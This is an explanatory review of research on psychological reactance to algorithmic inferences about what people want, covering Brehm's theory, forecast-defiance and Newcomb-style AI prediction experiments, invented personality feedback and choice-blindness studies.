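# Reactance when algorithms tell people what they really want

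## What reactance is, and what it means to be told what you want

Psychological reactance is an unpleasant motivation to win back a freedom that a person feels they are losing or have lost. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the idea in 1966 to explain why people often resist orders, advice and favours, and researchers have since applied it to health campaigns, marketing, psychotherapy and politics. A newer use of the idea concerns software that infers what people want from what they click, buy or write. Shops, streaming services, advertisers and chatbots make these inferences, and some show people the results, such as a film "picked for you" or a list of presumed interests.

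Some people dislike seeing such inferences about themselves. Often the reason is ordinary: the inference is wrong, it surprises them, or they distrust the company that made it. Reactance would be a more interesting reason, because people could feel it even when the inference is correct. Whether they do is hard to establish, because the answer depends on what counts as reactance and on what it means for a machine, or anyone, to know what somebody wants.

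### Brehm's theory

*Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026), a handbook chapter on the theory, divides reactance into four steps: a freedom, a threat to it, arousal, and restoration.

Brehm used "a freedom" to mean a particular act or opinion that a person knows is open to them and feels able to carry out. *New Directions in Reactance Research*, the editorial of a journal's special issue, likewise says that people think of themselves as free only in certain situations. Someone who never regarded the evening's film as theirs to choose loses no freedom when a partner chooses it.

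A ban removes a freedom, while pressure or advice only threatens it. A favour can also threaten a freedom, because it brings pressure to return it. The threat arouses discomfort, hostility or anger, which pushes the person to get the freedom back. The most direct way is to do the forbidden thing. Psychologists call this a boomerang effect, a move in the opposite direction from the one advised or predicted. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of American college students who drank more after the legal drinking age rose from 18 to 21. Less directly, people may criticise whoever made the threat, watch others do what they cannot, or come to find the forbidden option more attractive. If nothing works, they may give up, and reactance then turns into something like learned helplessness, in which people become passive because they have concluded that their efforts make no difference.

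How strongly people react depends mostly on how much the freedom matters to them and how large the threat is. The encyclopedia entry *Reactance Theory* describes a 1977 experiment in which Sharon Brehm and Marsha Weinraub put a toy behind a high or low barrier and paired it with either a similar toy or one too different to be a substitute. Children were more likely to choose the toy behind the barrier when the barrier was high and the toys were different.

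Reactance also depends on whether the threat seems personal. Fitzsimons and Lehmann (2004), in *Reactance to Recommendations*, illustrate Brehm's point with an order from a superior, which provokes more reactance than a shop running out of a flavour of ice cream. Signs of an intent to persuade also increase reactance, and so, apparently, does a human-like messenger. Steindl, Jonas and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Psychological Reactance*, review two studies in which people read advice on saving energy as plain text, beside a picture of a robotic agent, or beside a short film of the agent. The more social the presentation, the more the advice seemed to threaten their freedom.

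Ending a message by telling people the choice is theirs often lowers reactance, although it can do nothing or backfire when the message was already gentle. People who feel unsure beforehand react less to a controlling message than people who feel safe and certain. Steindl and colleagues report that people tend to resist a restriction that might not happen but rationalise one that certainly will.

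Reactance can also carry over from one situation to an unrelated one. In *The reactive spiral* (2024), an experiment with 130 participants, some people did a writing task that induced reactance and then read an unrelated message announcing a severe restriction. They reported feeling angrier and more threatened than people who had done a harmless writing task, but they were no more likely to say they would complain to the university's president.

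### How psychologists measure it

Brehm thought that nobody could measure reactance directly. For decades researchers inferred it from its supposed effects, such as rejecting advice, but people reject advice for many reasons. James Dillard and Lijiang Shen published the now dominant method in 2005. Participants read a message, then rate four statements about threat, such as "The message tried to make a decision for me", and how irritated, angry, annoyed and aggravated they feel. Then they write down what they thought while reading, and coders sort these thoughts into supportive, neutral and negative.

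Dillard and Shen compared four statistical models of how the threat affects the person's attitude to the message: through anger alone, through counterarguing alone, through both with separate effects, or through a blend of the two. The blend fitted best, and a 2013 meta-analysis of 20 studies supported this result. In *Rebels for a Reason*, Schumpe and Leander (2025) point out that Brehm defined reactance as a drive towards a goal, whereas the standard measure picks up thoughts and feelings. They add that the field still has no general account of the process that produces reactance.

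Trait reactance is a person's general tendency to respond this way. The usual questionnaire is the Hong Psychological Reactance Scale, which comes in several lengths. *Reactance to Social Authority in Entertainment-Education Media*, a trial protocol, reproduces an 11-item version with answers from 1 to 5. People rate how far they agree, for instance, that regulations trigger resistance in them or that they find contradicting others stimulating. One item close to the subject of this report is about being irritated when somebody points out what is already obvious to the person. Researchers disagree about how many separate tendencies the scale covers, and Rosenberg and colleagues relay the suspicion that such trait scales may only measure mood. So if people with high scores dislike an algorithm, that is fairly weak evidence that the algorithm threatened their freedom.

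Tests published in 2025 support the order of Brehm's steps but suggest that the effects are modest. In an online experiment with 955 people, Zhou, Li and Dillard (2025, *Pushing Reactance Theory*) found that the predicted sequence, in which people perceive a threat and then feel reactance, explained the data better than the logical alternatives. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025, *Words that trigger*) pooled 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants. Forceful language was associated with a sense of threat, and threat with reactance. Reactance was consistently but weakly associated with rejecting the advice, as Petrova (2026) explains in *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*, and results varied widely between studies.

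Another meta-analysis, *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), estimates the strength of these links. Across 33 studies, threatening language correlated with reactance at 0.20. Persuasion correlated with anger at −0.23 and with negative thoughts at −0.18. A correlation of 0.20 means that threatening language accounts for about 4% of the variation in reactance between people, so wording matters, but most of the variation has other sources.

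Nearly all of this work is about messages that tell people what to do. Brehm gave an example that bears on a separate question, whether a message about what a person already wants can threaten a freedom.

### Mr Smith's golf

Fitzsimons and Lehmann retell a story from Brehm's 1966 book. Mr Smith usually plays golf on Sunday afternoons, but sometimes he potters in his workshop instead. One Sunday Mrs Smith tells him he will have to play golf because she needs him out of the house. He would probably have played anyway, but now he feels much less like it, and the workshop becomes his most attractive option.

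Mrs Smith is right about what her husband likes, and he still gets to play golf. But he loses the option of doing something else, and with it the sense that the afternoon was his to arrange. If reactance works like this, being right about what someone wants does not prevent it.

Brehm made the story up, but he and John Sensenig ran a similar laboratory experiment, reported in *Attitude Change From an Implied Threat to Attitudinal Freedom* (Sensenig and Brehm, 1968). They had women students at Duke University rate their agreement with 15 opinions on 31-point scales. They then told each student that she would write short essays and that another student would choose which side both of them took. Each student received a note, supposedly from the other student but actually from the experimenter, which always assigned the side she already favoured. In some notes the sender politely expressed a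 preference for that side, if that was all right, while in the others the sender announced having decided on it. Before writing, everyone again rated the first issue, whether federal aid to church-run schools should stop.

Students who received the polite note moved 1.37 points further towards their own side. Students who received the announcement and expected four more like it moved 4.17 points away from the position they had held minutes earlier. They gained nothing by this, since they still had to write the essay and had no reason to think the sender would learn their opinion. They also didn't seem to be punishing someone they disliked, because the three groups rated the sender about equally likeable and competent.

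However, students who received the same blunt announcement but expected it only once moved away by just 0.27 points, which did not differ reliably from the polite condition. This suggests that a single correct guess about people's views may have little effect, even when they didn't ask for it, and that they may react much more strongly when they expect someone to keep deciding for them. The evidence is limited, because the study tested only 90 students on one issue.

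A larger difference between Mrs Smith and a recommendation engine is that she gives an order, whereas a prediction removes no options. Mr Smith could read a forecast that he will play golf, be unbothered by it, and go and play. A prediction might still provoke reactance, because a description can feel confining. Brehm's student Robert Wicklund suggested in 1974 that even a positive label such as "mother" may provoke reactance in someone who feels that it limits her. Steindl and colleagues describe a negotiation study in which women did better after the experimenters spelled out the stereotype that men are the better negotiators, but worse after a subtle reminder of it. The women who did better were reacting against a description, but they presumably thought it false or insulting, so the study does not show that people resist descriptions they recognise as true.

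### Four meanings of "what you want"

To say that an inference is correct, one has to say what it is about. André, Carmon and colleagues (2017), in *Consumer Choice and Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, mention a man who sits in front of the television every night but wishes he read more books. Suppose that he subscribes to a streaming service. "What he wants" could then mean any of the following:

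- A coming choice. At nine tonight he will start the next episode of a crime series.
- A stated preference. When the service asks which kinds of programme he likes, he ticks documentaries.
- A preference shown in behaviour. Over three months he has watched crime series on most evenings and given up on nearly every documentary within ten minutes.
- An endorsed value. When he thinks it over, he wants to be someone who reads, and he stands by that even on the evenings when he does not.

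An inferred preference is what a system concludes about any of these from data, without the man having told it. The same inference can be right in one sense and wrong in another. "You prefer crime series" fits his viewing history, but it contradicts the box he ticked and leaves out his wish to read. André and colleagues call that wish a metapreference, a preference about one's own preferences, and they worry that systems trained on past choices cannot detect metapreferences. Their other example is a recovering smoker with a long record of buying cigarettes, who keeps getting targeted marketing that brings the habit back to mind.

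Actual accuracy is how well an inference matches a later choice or some independent measure of the person. Perceived accuracy is how accurate the person judges the inference to be. Either can be higher than the other, and reactance could itself create a gap, since an annoyed man has a motive to deny that the service's prediction about him is right. He can also make the prediction false by watching something else. A researcher who wants to know how accurate a prediction was therefore needs a comparison group that never sees it.

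What the man watches tonight can confirm a forecast about tonight, but no event can confirm a claim about an endorsed value, such as that he truly values reading. The best available evidence is his own judgment after reflection, which is very close to perceived accuracy. Claims about values are therefore the hardest to check, and the ones a confident system could most easily talk someone into accepting.

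### Telling reactance from its neighbours

If the service tells the man that he will watch the crime series tonight and he gets annoyed, he may be feeling reactance, disbelief, or one of several other reactions that look similar from outside. One is privacy discomfort, which is unease that a system knows or shares something, whether or not he feels that any freedom is at risk. Another is algorithm aversion, relying on an algorithm less than on a human source that performs no better.

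| Response | What bothers him | What a researcher would see |
|---|---|---|
| Reactance | The prediction seems to take the decision out of his hands | He watches the series less often than similar viewers who never saw the prediction; a reminder that he is free to choose shrinks the difference |
| Disbelief | He thinks the prediction is false | He rates it as inaccurate; a good track record wins him over |
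| Privacy discomfort | The company keeps his viewing history | He stays uneasy even when the service predicts nothing; deleting the history helps |
| Algorithm aversion | A machine made the prediction | He accepts the same prediction from a friend who is right no more often |
| Plain disagreement | He has reasons to want something else | He gives them without anger and watches what he would have watched anyway |

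In practice the responses mix, and the standard questionnaire does not separate them well. Someone angry about surveillance will score high on anger, and someone who calmly disagrees will list negative thoughts. The items about threatened freedom identify reactance better than either of these measures, and a change in behaviour relative to a comparison group identifies it better still. Even behaviour can mislead, because people may also shift their choices towards a prediction they are shown, an effect psychologists call anchoring. If some viewers do this while others rebel, the average may not change. The editorial *New Directions in Reactance Research* remarks that researchers often use "reactance" as an explanation after the fact, and it is tempting to do the same in studies of algorithms.

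### Two rival predictions

André and colleagues apply Brehm's reasoning to algorithms. Choosing benefits people beyond the option they get, because they take credit for good outcomes and like an option better when they picked it themselves. An algorithm that anticipates their preferences can find them a better option and still leave them less satisfied if they feel they no longer control the choice. On this view, better prediction can backfire, presumably because it makes a person's own deliberation seem to add less. André and colleagues expect people to be most reluctant to hand over choices that bear on their identity, such as whom to date, which charity to support or which church to join.

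They call their article speculative, and it includes counterevidence. In France, doctors decided whether to withdraw life support from newborns in intensive care, while doctors in the United States left the decision to the parents. In interviews with parents whose babies had died, the French parents showed less distress than the Americans, and most were grateful that the doctors had decided. The circumstances are extreme, but they show that losing a choice can be a relief.

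Self-verification theory predicts something different. William Swann, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, proposed in 1983 that people want others to see them as they see themselves, an idea he credits to a 1945 work by Prescott Lecky. The encyclopedia entry *Self-Verification* gives the example of someone who sees himself as submissive and wants others to recognise him as submissive. People rely on their self-views to predict how others will treat them and to know how to act, and they lose that guidance when others misread them. The preference extends even to unflattering self-views.

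If Swann is right, people should welcome inferences that fit their view of themselves and resist only those that don't. Swann and Stephen Read tested part of this in a 1981 experiment described in *The self and identity negotiation* (2016). They told people who thought themselves likeable or dislikeable that a stranger had already formed an impression of them. Those who suspected that the impression was wrong worked harder to draw out reactions that confirmed their own view of themselves.

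Both theories could be true, since Swann's concerns whether a message fits the person's self-view and Brehm's concerns whether it threatens a freedom. This makes some results hard to interpret. If the man with the television is told that he prefers watching to reading, his viewing history will support the claim. If he objects, that looks like resistance to an accurate inference. But Swann's theory would also predict the objection, even without a threat to his freedom, because the man thinks of himself as a reader who has fallen out of the habit.

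The theories make different predictions about inferences that the person agrees with. If the service tells the man that he likes crime series, which he would readily admit, Swann's theory implies that he will be pleased or at least indifferent. Brehm's implies that his reaction depends on how the service puts it. A passing remark should do no harm, but if the service announces that he will watch one tonight and starts the episode, he is in Mr Smith's position and may read a book instead.

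## People told in advance what they will choose

To test whether a forecast can provoke reactance without an order, researchers can tell people what they are about to choose, leave every option open, and count how often they choose something else. Few researchers have tried this, and their results conflict. People defied the forecasts in an experiment from the 1970s but mostly did not in a larger one from 2024. In experiments from 2026, many people gave up money because they thought a machine had foreseen their choice.

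### A personality test and two card designs

*Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?* (Gorny, Groos and Strobel, 2024) describes an experiment from *Arousal of Psychological Reactance as a Consequence of Predicting an Individual's Behaviour* (T. E. Hannah, E. R. Hannah and B. Wattie, 1975). Participants took a personality test and then chose repeatedly between two card designs. Partway through, the experimenters told them that the test had predicted their remaining choices, and described its accuracy as low, medium or high. Participants told that the accuracy was medium or high went against the predictions more often than those told it was low.

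Reactance would produce this pattern, because a forecaster threatens people's freedom only when it is right often enough to make their next choice look settled. Disbelief would not, because people who think a test is worthless have no reason to deliberately contradict it.

The experimenters deceived participants about both the predictions and their accuracy. They varied only how accurate people thought the forecasts were, so the result can't show how people respond to a forecast that really is accurate. They also paid everyone the same whatever they chose, so some participants may have picked the less attractive card because they enjoyed proving a psychologist wrong. People who would lose something by defying a forecast might behave differently.

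### Defiance as evidence of freedom

Gorny and colleagues use a small mathematical model to explain why people would pay to prove a forecast of their choice wrong. The reason is not obvious, because people can ignore a mistaken forecast, and a correct one matches what they wanted anyway. The model adds the assumption that people like to believe they have free will.

The person in the model chooses an action x, which brings a benefit u(x) at a cost αx. They also get satisfaction v(p), where p is how strongly they believe they are free, so their total satisfaction is u(x) − αx + v(p). They don't know whether they have free will or something determines their choices in advance. If they have free will, their choices often land far from a forecast, whereas predetermined choices tend to land close to it.

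People can't directly observe which world they are in, but they can observe what they do and update their belief using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Doing what was forecast is evidence of being determined, so it lowers p, while doing something else raises it. Even a forecast of what a person was already going to do therefore gives them a reason to do something different.

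An example with two options and made-up numbers illustrates the trade-off. Suppose someone values the predicted option at 10 and the other at 8, so defying the forecast means giving up 2. The person starts out 50% sure of being free. A free person would match the forecast half the time, while an unfree person would match it as often as the forecaster is accurate, say 90% of the time.

If the person follows the forecast, the probability that they are free drops to (0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9), or about 36%. If they defy it, the probability rises to (0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 83%. Defiance therefore buys 0.476 of a full belief in freedom. If satisfaction rises in proportion to belief, the purchase is worth making when full belief is worth more than 2 ÷ 0.476, which is about 4.2. The same calculation for other forecasters gives these results:

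| Accuracy of the forecaster | Belief in being free after following | Belief in being free after defying | Defying pays if full belief is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 45% | 56% | 19.8 |
| 75% | 40% | 67% | 7.5 |
| 90% | 36% | 83% | 4.2 |
| 100% | 33% | 100% | 3.0 |

In this version, people resist accurate forecasters more, because contradicting a good forecaster is stronger evidence of freedom than contradicting a poor one. That fits the card experiment. This version also implies that some people will go along with even a perfect forecast, because feeling free is worth less than 2 to them.

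In the two-option version, people who are unsure whether they are free should defy the forecast most. Gorny and colleagues instead argue that people with a stronger initial belief in their freedom should deviate more. But defying can't raise belief much in someone who is already convinced. Someone who starts out 90% sure of being free and faces the 90% forecaster ends up 83% sure after following the forecast and 98% sure after defying it. Full belief would have to be worth about 13.8 for that small gain to justify defying.

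A philosophical objection is that the model equates being free with being hard to predict, but someone who reliably takes the better option because it is better does not seem less free. A person who sees this has no reason to be troubled when they do what a forecast said. Defying a forecast is also poor evidence of freedom if the forecast caused the defiance, since anyone who always does the opposite of what they are told is easy to predict. The model can still describe how people feel, even if the reasoning it attributes to them is bad.

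### Forecasts of generosity

Gorny and colleagues tested their idea on 754 people recruited online from the United States and Britain. The participants played a dictator game, in which one player receives money and decides how much to give to an anonymous stranger, who has no say. The stake was 200 points, worth £2. Everyone made the decision as the giver, and a computer later picked at random who would actually have that role.

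To make the forecasts, the researchers trained a simple classifier on about 15,700 decisions from earlier dictator games. It used facts such as age, gender, education, income, religiosity and number of siblings to predict which of three ranges a person's gift would fall into: up to a quarter of the money, between a quarter and a half, or more than half. A participant might read "You will send Player B between 51 and 100 Points."

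The experiment had three groups. The first learned that the AI tool existed but received no prediction. The second received the prediction directly from the tool. In the third, a human expert who had tried the tool beforehand decided whether to pass the prediction on. The experts were three people from a preliminary survey who used AI at least weekly. Two approved the tool and one did not, so some participants in the third group read that the expert had not found the tool helpful and that they would get no prediction.

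The researchers computed a forecast for everyone, including people who never saw theirs. This let them measure how far each gift fell outside its predicted range and compare people who had seen their forecast with people who hadn't.

| What participants received | Average share given | Average distance from the predicted range, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 35.8% | 2.9 below |
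| Prediction from the AI tool | 31.5% | 4.3 below |
| Prediction passed on by an expert | 31.7% | 4.2 below |
| Prediction withheld by an expert | 29.1% | 6.9 below |

Seeing a prediction did not reliably make people choose outside the predicted range. Deviation rose by 1 to 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. But people did give less on average, with the share of the money they gave falling from 35.8% to 31.5% when the prediction came straight from the tool, and to 31.1% in the expert group as a whole. Both drops were statistically significant, and each was about nine pence out of two pounds. Whether the prediction came directly from the tool or with an expert's approval made no detectable difference.

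People high in trait reactance did leave the predicted range. Gorny and colleagues gave everyone a reactance questionnaire after the game and separately analyzed the 346 people who scored above the middle of their group. Among them, those who saw the tool's prediction landed about 3.6 points further below the predicted range than those who saw no prediction. The prediction had no significant effect on people with lower scores.

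### Whether people were defying the forecast

Gorny and colleagues regard reactance as a key mechanism behind these results. Their strongest evidence is the finding about high scorers, but it is fragile. They analysed the two halves of the sample separately, and an effect can be significant in one half but not the other even if it differs little between them. Participants also answered the questionnaire after the game, so being predicted could have influenced their answers.

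The behaviour of people whose expert withheld the prediction is harder to explain, because they gave the least of anyone although they had no forecast to defy. Among high scorers, those denied a forecast by the expert also ended up furthest below their range, 6.5 points lower than the group without predictions. Gorny and colleagues suggest that people were answering unkindness with unkindness, though the stranger who lost the money had done nothing to them. Brehm's theory could apply, since the expert had taken away something that participants had just read about. But they would then be reacting to a refusal, so their behaviour would not show how it feels to be predicted.

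Anchoring could also explain why people who saw a forecast gave less. Among the 460 participants who gave an amount inside their predicted range, those who received no prediction gave 46.8% on average, and those who saw the tool's prediction gave about 5.4 points less. Most of the forecasts were apparently for the middle range, from a quarter to a half of the money. Someone who planned to split the money evenly was therefore at the top of the range, and a pull towards its centre, around 38%, would lower the gift without taking it outside. These smaller gifts are hard to explain as reactance because they still matched the prediction.

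This comparison is also weak, because the forecast may have changed who ended up inside the range. If it pushed some people out and drew others in, the people among the 460 who saw a forecast may be different kinds of people from those who saw none.

Gorny and colleagues considered whether the forecast had influenced participants by suggesting what other people do. They asked participants how much they thought others gave and how appropriate each range was, and found no significant differences between treatments. This is evidence against the idea that participants revised their view of what is normal, but it doesn't rule out anchoring, which can shift an answer without changing those beliefs.

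Someone told that they will give between a quarter and a half can defy the forecast by giving either more or less than that. On average, people changed only by giving less, which also left them with more money. They may have used the forecast of modest generosity as an excuse to give less. To separate the explanations, a researcher could assign the displayed range at random. Anchoring would move gifts towards whichever range people saw, while reactance would move them away from it.

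Privacy discomfort seems a less likely cause. The researchers measured concern about data privacy in 634 of the participants, and controlling for it hardly changed the results. But all of them had signed up to a platform that handles their personal data, so they may have been unusually relaxed about privacy.

Gorny and colleagues expect more accurate and more specific forecasts to have a bigger effect, but their own forecasts were a weak test of that. On earlier data, the classifier picked the correct one of three ranges 61.7% of the time, against 33.3% for random guessing. But about 70% of the earlier gifts lay in the middle range, so always guessing "middle" would have been right more often. The classifier had learned little about individuals. Participants read instead that it improved on a random guess by 85.1%, which is correct (61.7 is 85% more than 33.3) but easy to misread as 85% accuracy.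 The experiment therefore shows how people respond to a vague forecast with an impressive description, but not how they would respond if a machine named the exact sum they had in mind.

### Rivals, partners and the flight of a moth

Neither experiment gave participants a practical reason to hide what they were going to do. Poker players have such a reason, because they can lose money if opponents predict their play, whereas dance partners need to anticipate each other's steps to avoid colliding. Ybarra, Keller and colleagues (2010) argue in *Being Unpredictable Friend or Foe Matters* that whether people want others to predict them depends on whether they are competing or cooperating.

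In their first study, they put some participants in a competitive situation and others in a cooperative one, then asked everyone to draw the flight path of a moth as part of a separate study. People in the competitive situation drew paths that were more variable and harder to predict. The measure is clever because participants had nothing to gain by disguising the moth's path, and few would have thought of using it to hide their intentions. In the second study, people who expected to compete described themselves as harder to predict, less willing to open up and more willing to mislead.

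A University of Michigan press release, *Can companies really predict what we like online?* (2010), reports a total of about 200 college students and applies the findings to business. One of the researchers, Jeffrey Sanchez-Burks, advised marketers to think twice about showing off their predictions unless they were sure that customers saw them as a benevolent partner. The release also describes people as naturally averse to being predicted. The experiments don't establish this, since they compared rivals with partners and found that people's reactions depended on the relationship.

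The behaviour need not involve reactance either. A poker player can keep a straight face without feeling that the other players threaten a freedom. But the finding offers another reason why someone might resist a correct inference. A shop that knows what a customer wants might find them a better product or charge them more for the same one, and a customer who suspects it will charge more has good reason to be evasive. Greater accuracy then gives the customer more reason to resist, because the shop can do more harm with a good prediction. A customer who trusted the shop might welcome the same prediction. Ybarra and colleagues did not test this with shops or algorithms, so applying their finding here is an extrapolation from students and moths.

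### Two boxes and a prediction nobody sees

People often know that a company has predicted their behaviour without knowing what it predicted. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) studied this situation in four experiments with 1,305 people. They used a version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick analysed in 1969.

Each participant saw two boxes and could take both or only Box B. Box A held $1. According to the instructions, an AI had already predicted the choice. Box B held $3 if the prediction was "only Box B" and nothing if it was "both boxes". Participants did not learn the prediction before choosing, and they knew that nothing they did could change the contents.

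Whatever is in Box B, taking both boxes earns a dollar more than taking only Box B. In the first experiment, 41 of 100 people took only Box B when an AI had supposedly predicted their choice, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel had supposedly filled the box. The gap was larger in the second experiment, which had 601 people. There, 45% took only Box B in the AI condition, compared with about 15% when the contents were random. No AI actually made any predictions, and the researchers gave no hint about how accurate it might be.

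Before choosing, some participants in the second experiment talked with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. It asked about the last expensive thing they had bought, about luck and planning, and about how they would feel after losing a gamble. The researchers had instructed it to make people feel understood and predicted, and to end by describing their personality and saying that it knew what they would do next, without naming the choice. Of these participants, 42% took only Box B, about the same as the 45% among people who had no conversation. The short personality description and the claim to know their next move therefore seem to have made people neither more deferential nor more rebellious, at least on average.

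Naito and Shirado explain the results by two ways of reasoning. Someone who reasons causally takes both boxes because their contents are already fixed. Someone who reasons evidentially treats their own choice as a clue to the prediction. If they are the kind of person who takes only Box B, the AI probably foresaw it, and the $3 is probably there. Philosophers have defended both ways of reasoning, so giving up the dollar is not necessarily a mistake.

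With these payoffs, however, evidential reasoning favours taking only Box B if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. Participants put its accuracy at about 62% on average. At that level, Box B alone is worth 0.62 × $3, or $1.86, while both boxes are worth $1 + 0.38 × $3, or $2.14. Some participants rated the AI's accuracy higher than the average, but those who took only Box B did not rate it significantly higher than those who took both, so something besides a calculation about accuracy must have separated the two groups.

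Some participants who took only Box B were trying to outwit the AI. One wrote, "I tried to do the opposite that the AI could predict." Another thought the chatbot had noticed their aversion to risk and would expect them to take the safe dollar, so they took only Box B. If that guess had been right, the box would have been empty and they would have left with nothing. These people meant to defy the prediction but were counted with those who deferred to it. Because the prediction was hidden, researchers cannot tell from the choices alone how many people were defying it and how many were deferring to it.

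Beliefs about free will and determinism showed no association with what people chose, so this experiment does not support the model of defiance as evidence of freedom. It is only weak evidence against the model, which concerns forecasts that people can see and deliberately contradict. People who liked taking risks were more likely to take only Box B. So were people who knew more about AI, so the effect does not seem to come from ignorance of the technology.

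The effect does not seem to depend on the predictor being a machine. In a third experiment, 303 people read stories with the same structure as the box game. In one, a company has already decided whether to offer the reader a job, based on a prediction about whether they will interview elsewhere, and another firm now invites them to interview. People made the choice that corresponds to taking only Box B in 11% of cases without a prediction, 27% when an AI had made one, and 37% when a human expert had. The stories involved no real money, but the results suggest that people defer to predictors in general, and somewhat less to AI than to human experts.

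A few of the written explanations sound like reactance. One person distrusted AI and would rather know that missing an interview was their own decision than hear that an AI had determined it. Others disliked the idea of a company that hires this way, which is disagreement rather than reactance.

In the last experiment, 201 people played the box game five times and learned after each round what the AI had predicted. For half of them, the prediction was always "both boxes", so Box B was always empty. The share who took only Box B fell over the rounds, as one would expect, though 31% still did so in the fifth round. For the other half, the prediction was always "only Box B". These people could have collected $4 by taking both boxes and proving the AI wrong, but the share who took only Box B stayed about the same.

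Across the two groups, the proportion of correct predictions rose from 50.7% in the first round to 59.2% in the last. The AI made the same prediction every time, so the proportion rose because some participants changed their choices to match, not because the AI was getting to know them.

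## Invented feedback about people's character, choices and feelings

The AI's prediction in the box experiments was made up. Psychologists have long used invented feedback to study how people respond to information about themselves, for example by giving them a personality profile picked at random or telling them they chose something they didn't.

Using invented feedback rules out accuracy as an explanation for how people respond. A random profile is as likely to fit one sort of person as another, so accuracy can't explain why some sorts of people accept it and others resist it. When researchers secretly reverse a person's answer, the feedback is always wrong, so people can't be accepting it because it is right.

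Many participants accepted the invented feedback, and some changed their preferences to match it. This is over-acceptance, which means adopting a system's account of oneself without good grounds, even when it is wrong. Others did the opposite of what their profile implied, even though the profile was flattering and they believed it about as much as other participants did.

### Personality quizzes

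People enjoy finding out what type they are, but being one type rules out being another. Someone who learns that she is a "neat freak" also learns that she is not a slob. Wu, Cutright and Fitzsimons (2011), in *How Asking “Who Am I?” Affects What Consumers Buy*, predicted that people who dislike limits would therefore resist even a pleasant description of themselves. Participants in their five studies had each chosen their study from several on offer, so they were less likely to be rebelling against having to take a quiz.

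In the first study, 79 students answered personality and IQ questions. They also filled in a questionnaire about whether they see themselves mainly as separate individuals with their own traits (an independent self-construal) or mainly through their relationships and roles (an interdependent one). Each student then received invented scores. Some read that their personalities were more exciting than those of 95% of North Carolina college students and more competent than those of 70%, and the others read the reverse. In this competitive group, beating only 70% counted as bad news. The students then chose between two magazines, *Consumer Reports* and *Business 2.0*. Other students had rated the first as more competent and the second as more exciting.

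Strongly interdependent students tended to pick the magazine that matched their profile, while strongly independent students tended to pick the other one. The two groups did not differ reliably in how accurate they thought the profile was, so disbelief doesn't explain the difference in their choices. For the same reason, self-verification theory, the idea that people resist descriptions that clash with their self-view, doesn't explain it well either.

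The independent students might still have been trying to disprove the bad half of their scores, so Wu and colleagues gave another 58 students only the good half. The pattern was the same. Independent students who read that they were more exciting than 95% of their peers leaned towards *Consumer Reports*. In a separate study of 40 students, more interdependent students were more willing to use the scores to describe themselves.

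The last two studies were closer to what an online shop does. In one, 75 students chose between pairs of products, such as Energizer batteries and a pharmacy's own brand. They then read that their choices showed they were either more or less brand conscious than the average consumer, and what they were therefore likely to pick. After a second round of choices, they filled in the Hong scale of trait reactance. High scorers chose fewer brand-name products if they had read that they favoured brands, and more if they had read that they didn't. Low scorers chose in line with what they had read.

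The final study, run online with 112 adults, used a task meant to briefly change how they saw themselves. Participants counted the pronouns in a story about a trip to the city. The story contained 19 instances of either "I" and "me", meant to put people in an independent frame of mind, or "we" and "us", meant to put them in an interdependent one. This time some people received no profile.

| Invented profile | Brand-name products chosen after the "I" story | Brand-name products chosen after the "we" story |
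|---|---|---|
| More brand conscious than average | 3.13 | 5.09 |
| No profile | 4.06 | 3.83 |
| Less brand conscious than average | 5.05 | 3.00 |

The two groups made similar choices without a profile, but with one they moved in opposite directions by similar amounts. Averaging the two columns gives about 4.1, 3.9 and 4.0 for the three rows, so a researcher who ignored the difference between the groups would have concluded that the profiles had no effect.

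People who received a profile also rated four statements such as "I dislike that I am being told how brand conscious I am." Those who had read the "I" story agreed more, averaging 4.57 against 3.52 for the other group. These ratings statistically accounted for much of the difference in what the two groups chose. Wu and colleagues interpret the ratings as a feeling of constraint, but none of the statements mentions a freedom, and someone who just found the comparison rude or intrusive would also agree with them. The scale apparently ran from 1 to 5, so an average of 4.57 is a surprisingly strong reaction to a mild remark about shopping.

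The studies also had small samples, and several of the key results only just reached statistical significance. In the studies that measured people's dispositions, Wu and colleagues estimated the choices of people two standard deviations from the average. A group of 79 students would probably include only about two people this far from the average at each end, so the claim that such people actively chose against their profile relies on extending a trend past most of the data. Many experiments that try to shift people's outlook with a short reading task have also failed to replicate. Still, this is some of the most direct evidence that a description, without an order or a request, can push people away from what it describes.

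### Choices people never made

At Lund University in Sweden, researchers gave participants false information about a choice the participants had made seconds earlier. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter then slid the chosen photograph across the table and, for some pairs, asked the participant to explain the choice. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

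Participants immediately noticed 46 of the 354 switches, or 13%. Including people who later claimed to have noticed something raises the figure to at most 26%. People noticed the switch somewhat more often when they could look for as long as they liked, but no more often when the two faces were very different.

Most participants explained why they had preferred a face they had turned down. Their explanations were as detailed, emotional and confident as those for their real choices. Some praised a feature that only the rejected face had, so they could not have been describing their original reason. Johansson and colleagues named the effect choice blindness.

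In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) tested whether the false choice had any lasting influence by having 40 people choose between the faces a second time, with no tricks. People picked their original choice again 93.3% of the time when the experimenter had handed them the right photograph in the first round, but only 56.6% of the time when the experimenter had switched it. When they had not reported the switch, the figure was 43.8%, so they now usually preferred the face they had originally rejected. They also rated the rejected faces higher when they later saw each photograph on its own.

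Looking at these faces for longer cannot fully explain why people warmed to them. In a second experiment, the researchers openly gave another group the face they had rejected to look at for ten seconds. This group stuck to their original choice 78% of the time, compared with about 62% for people the researchers had misled.

Johansson and colleagues favour self-perception theory, which holds that people often have no direct access to their preferences and work them out from what they have done, as an observer would. Someone who believes she chose a face concludes that she must like it. On this account, a false record of past behaviour can create the preference it appears to show.

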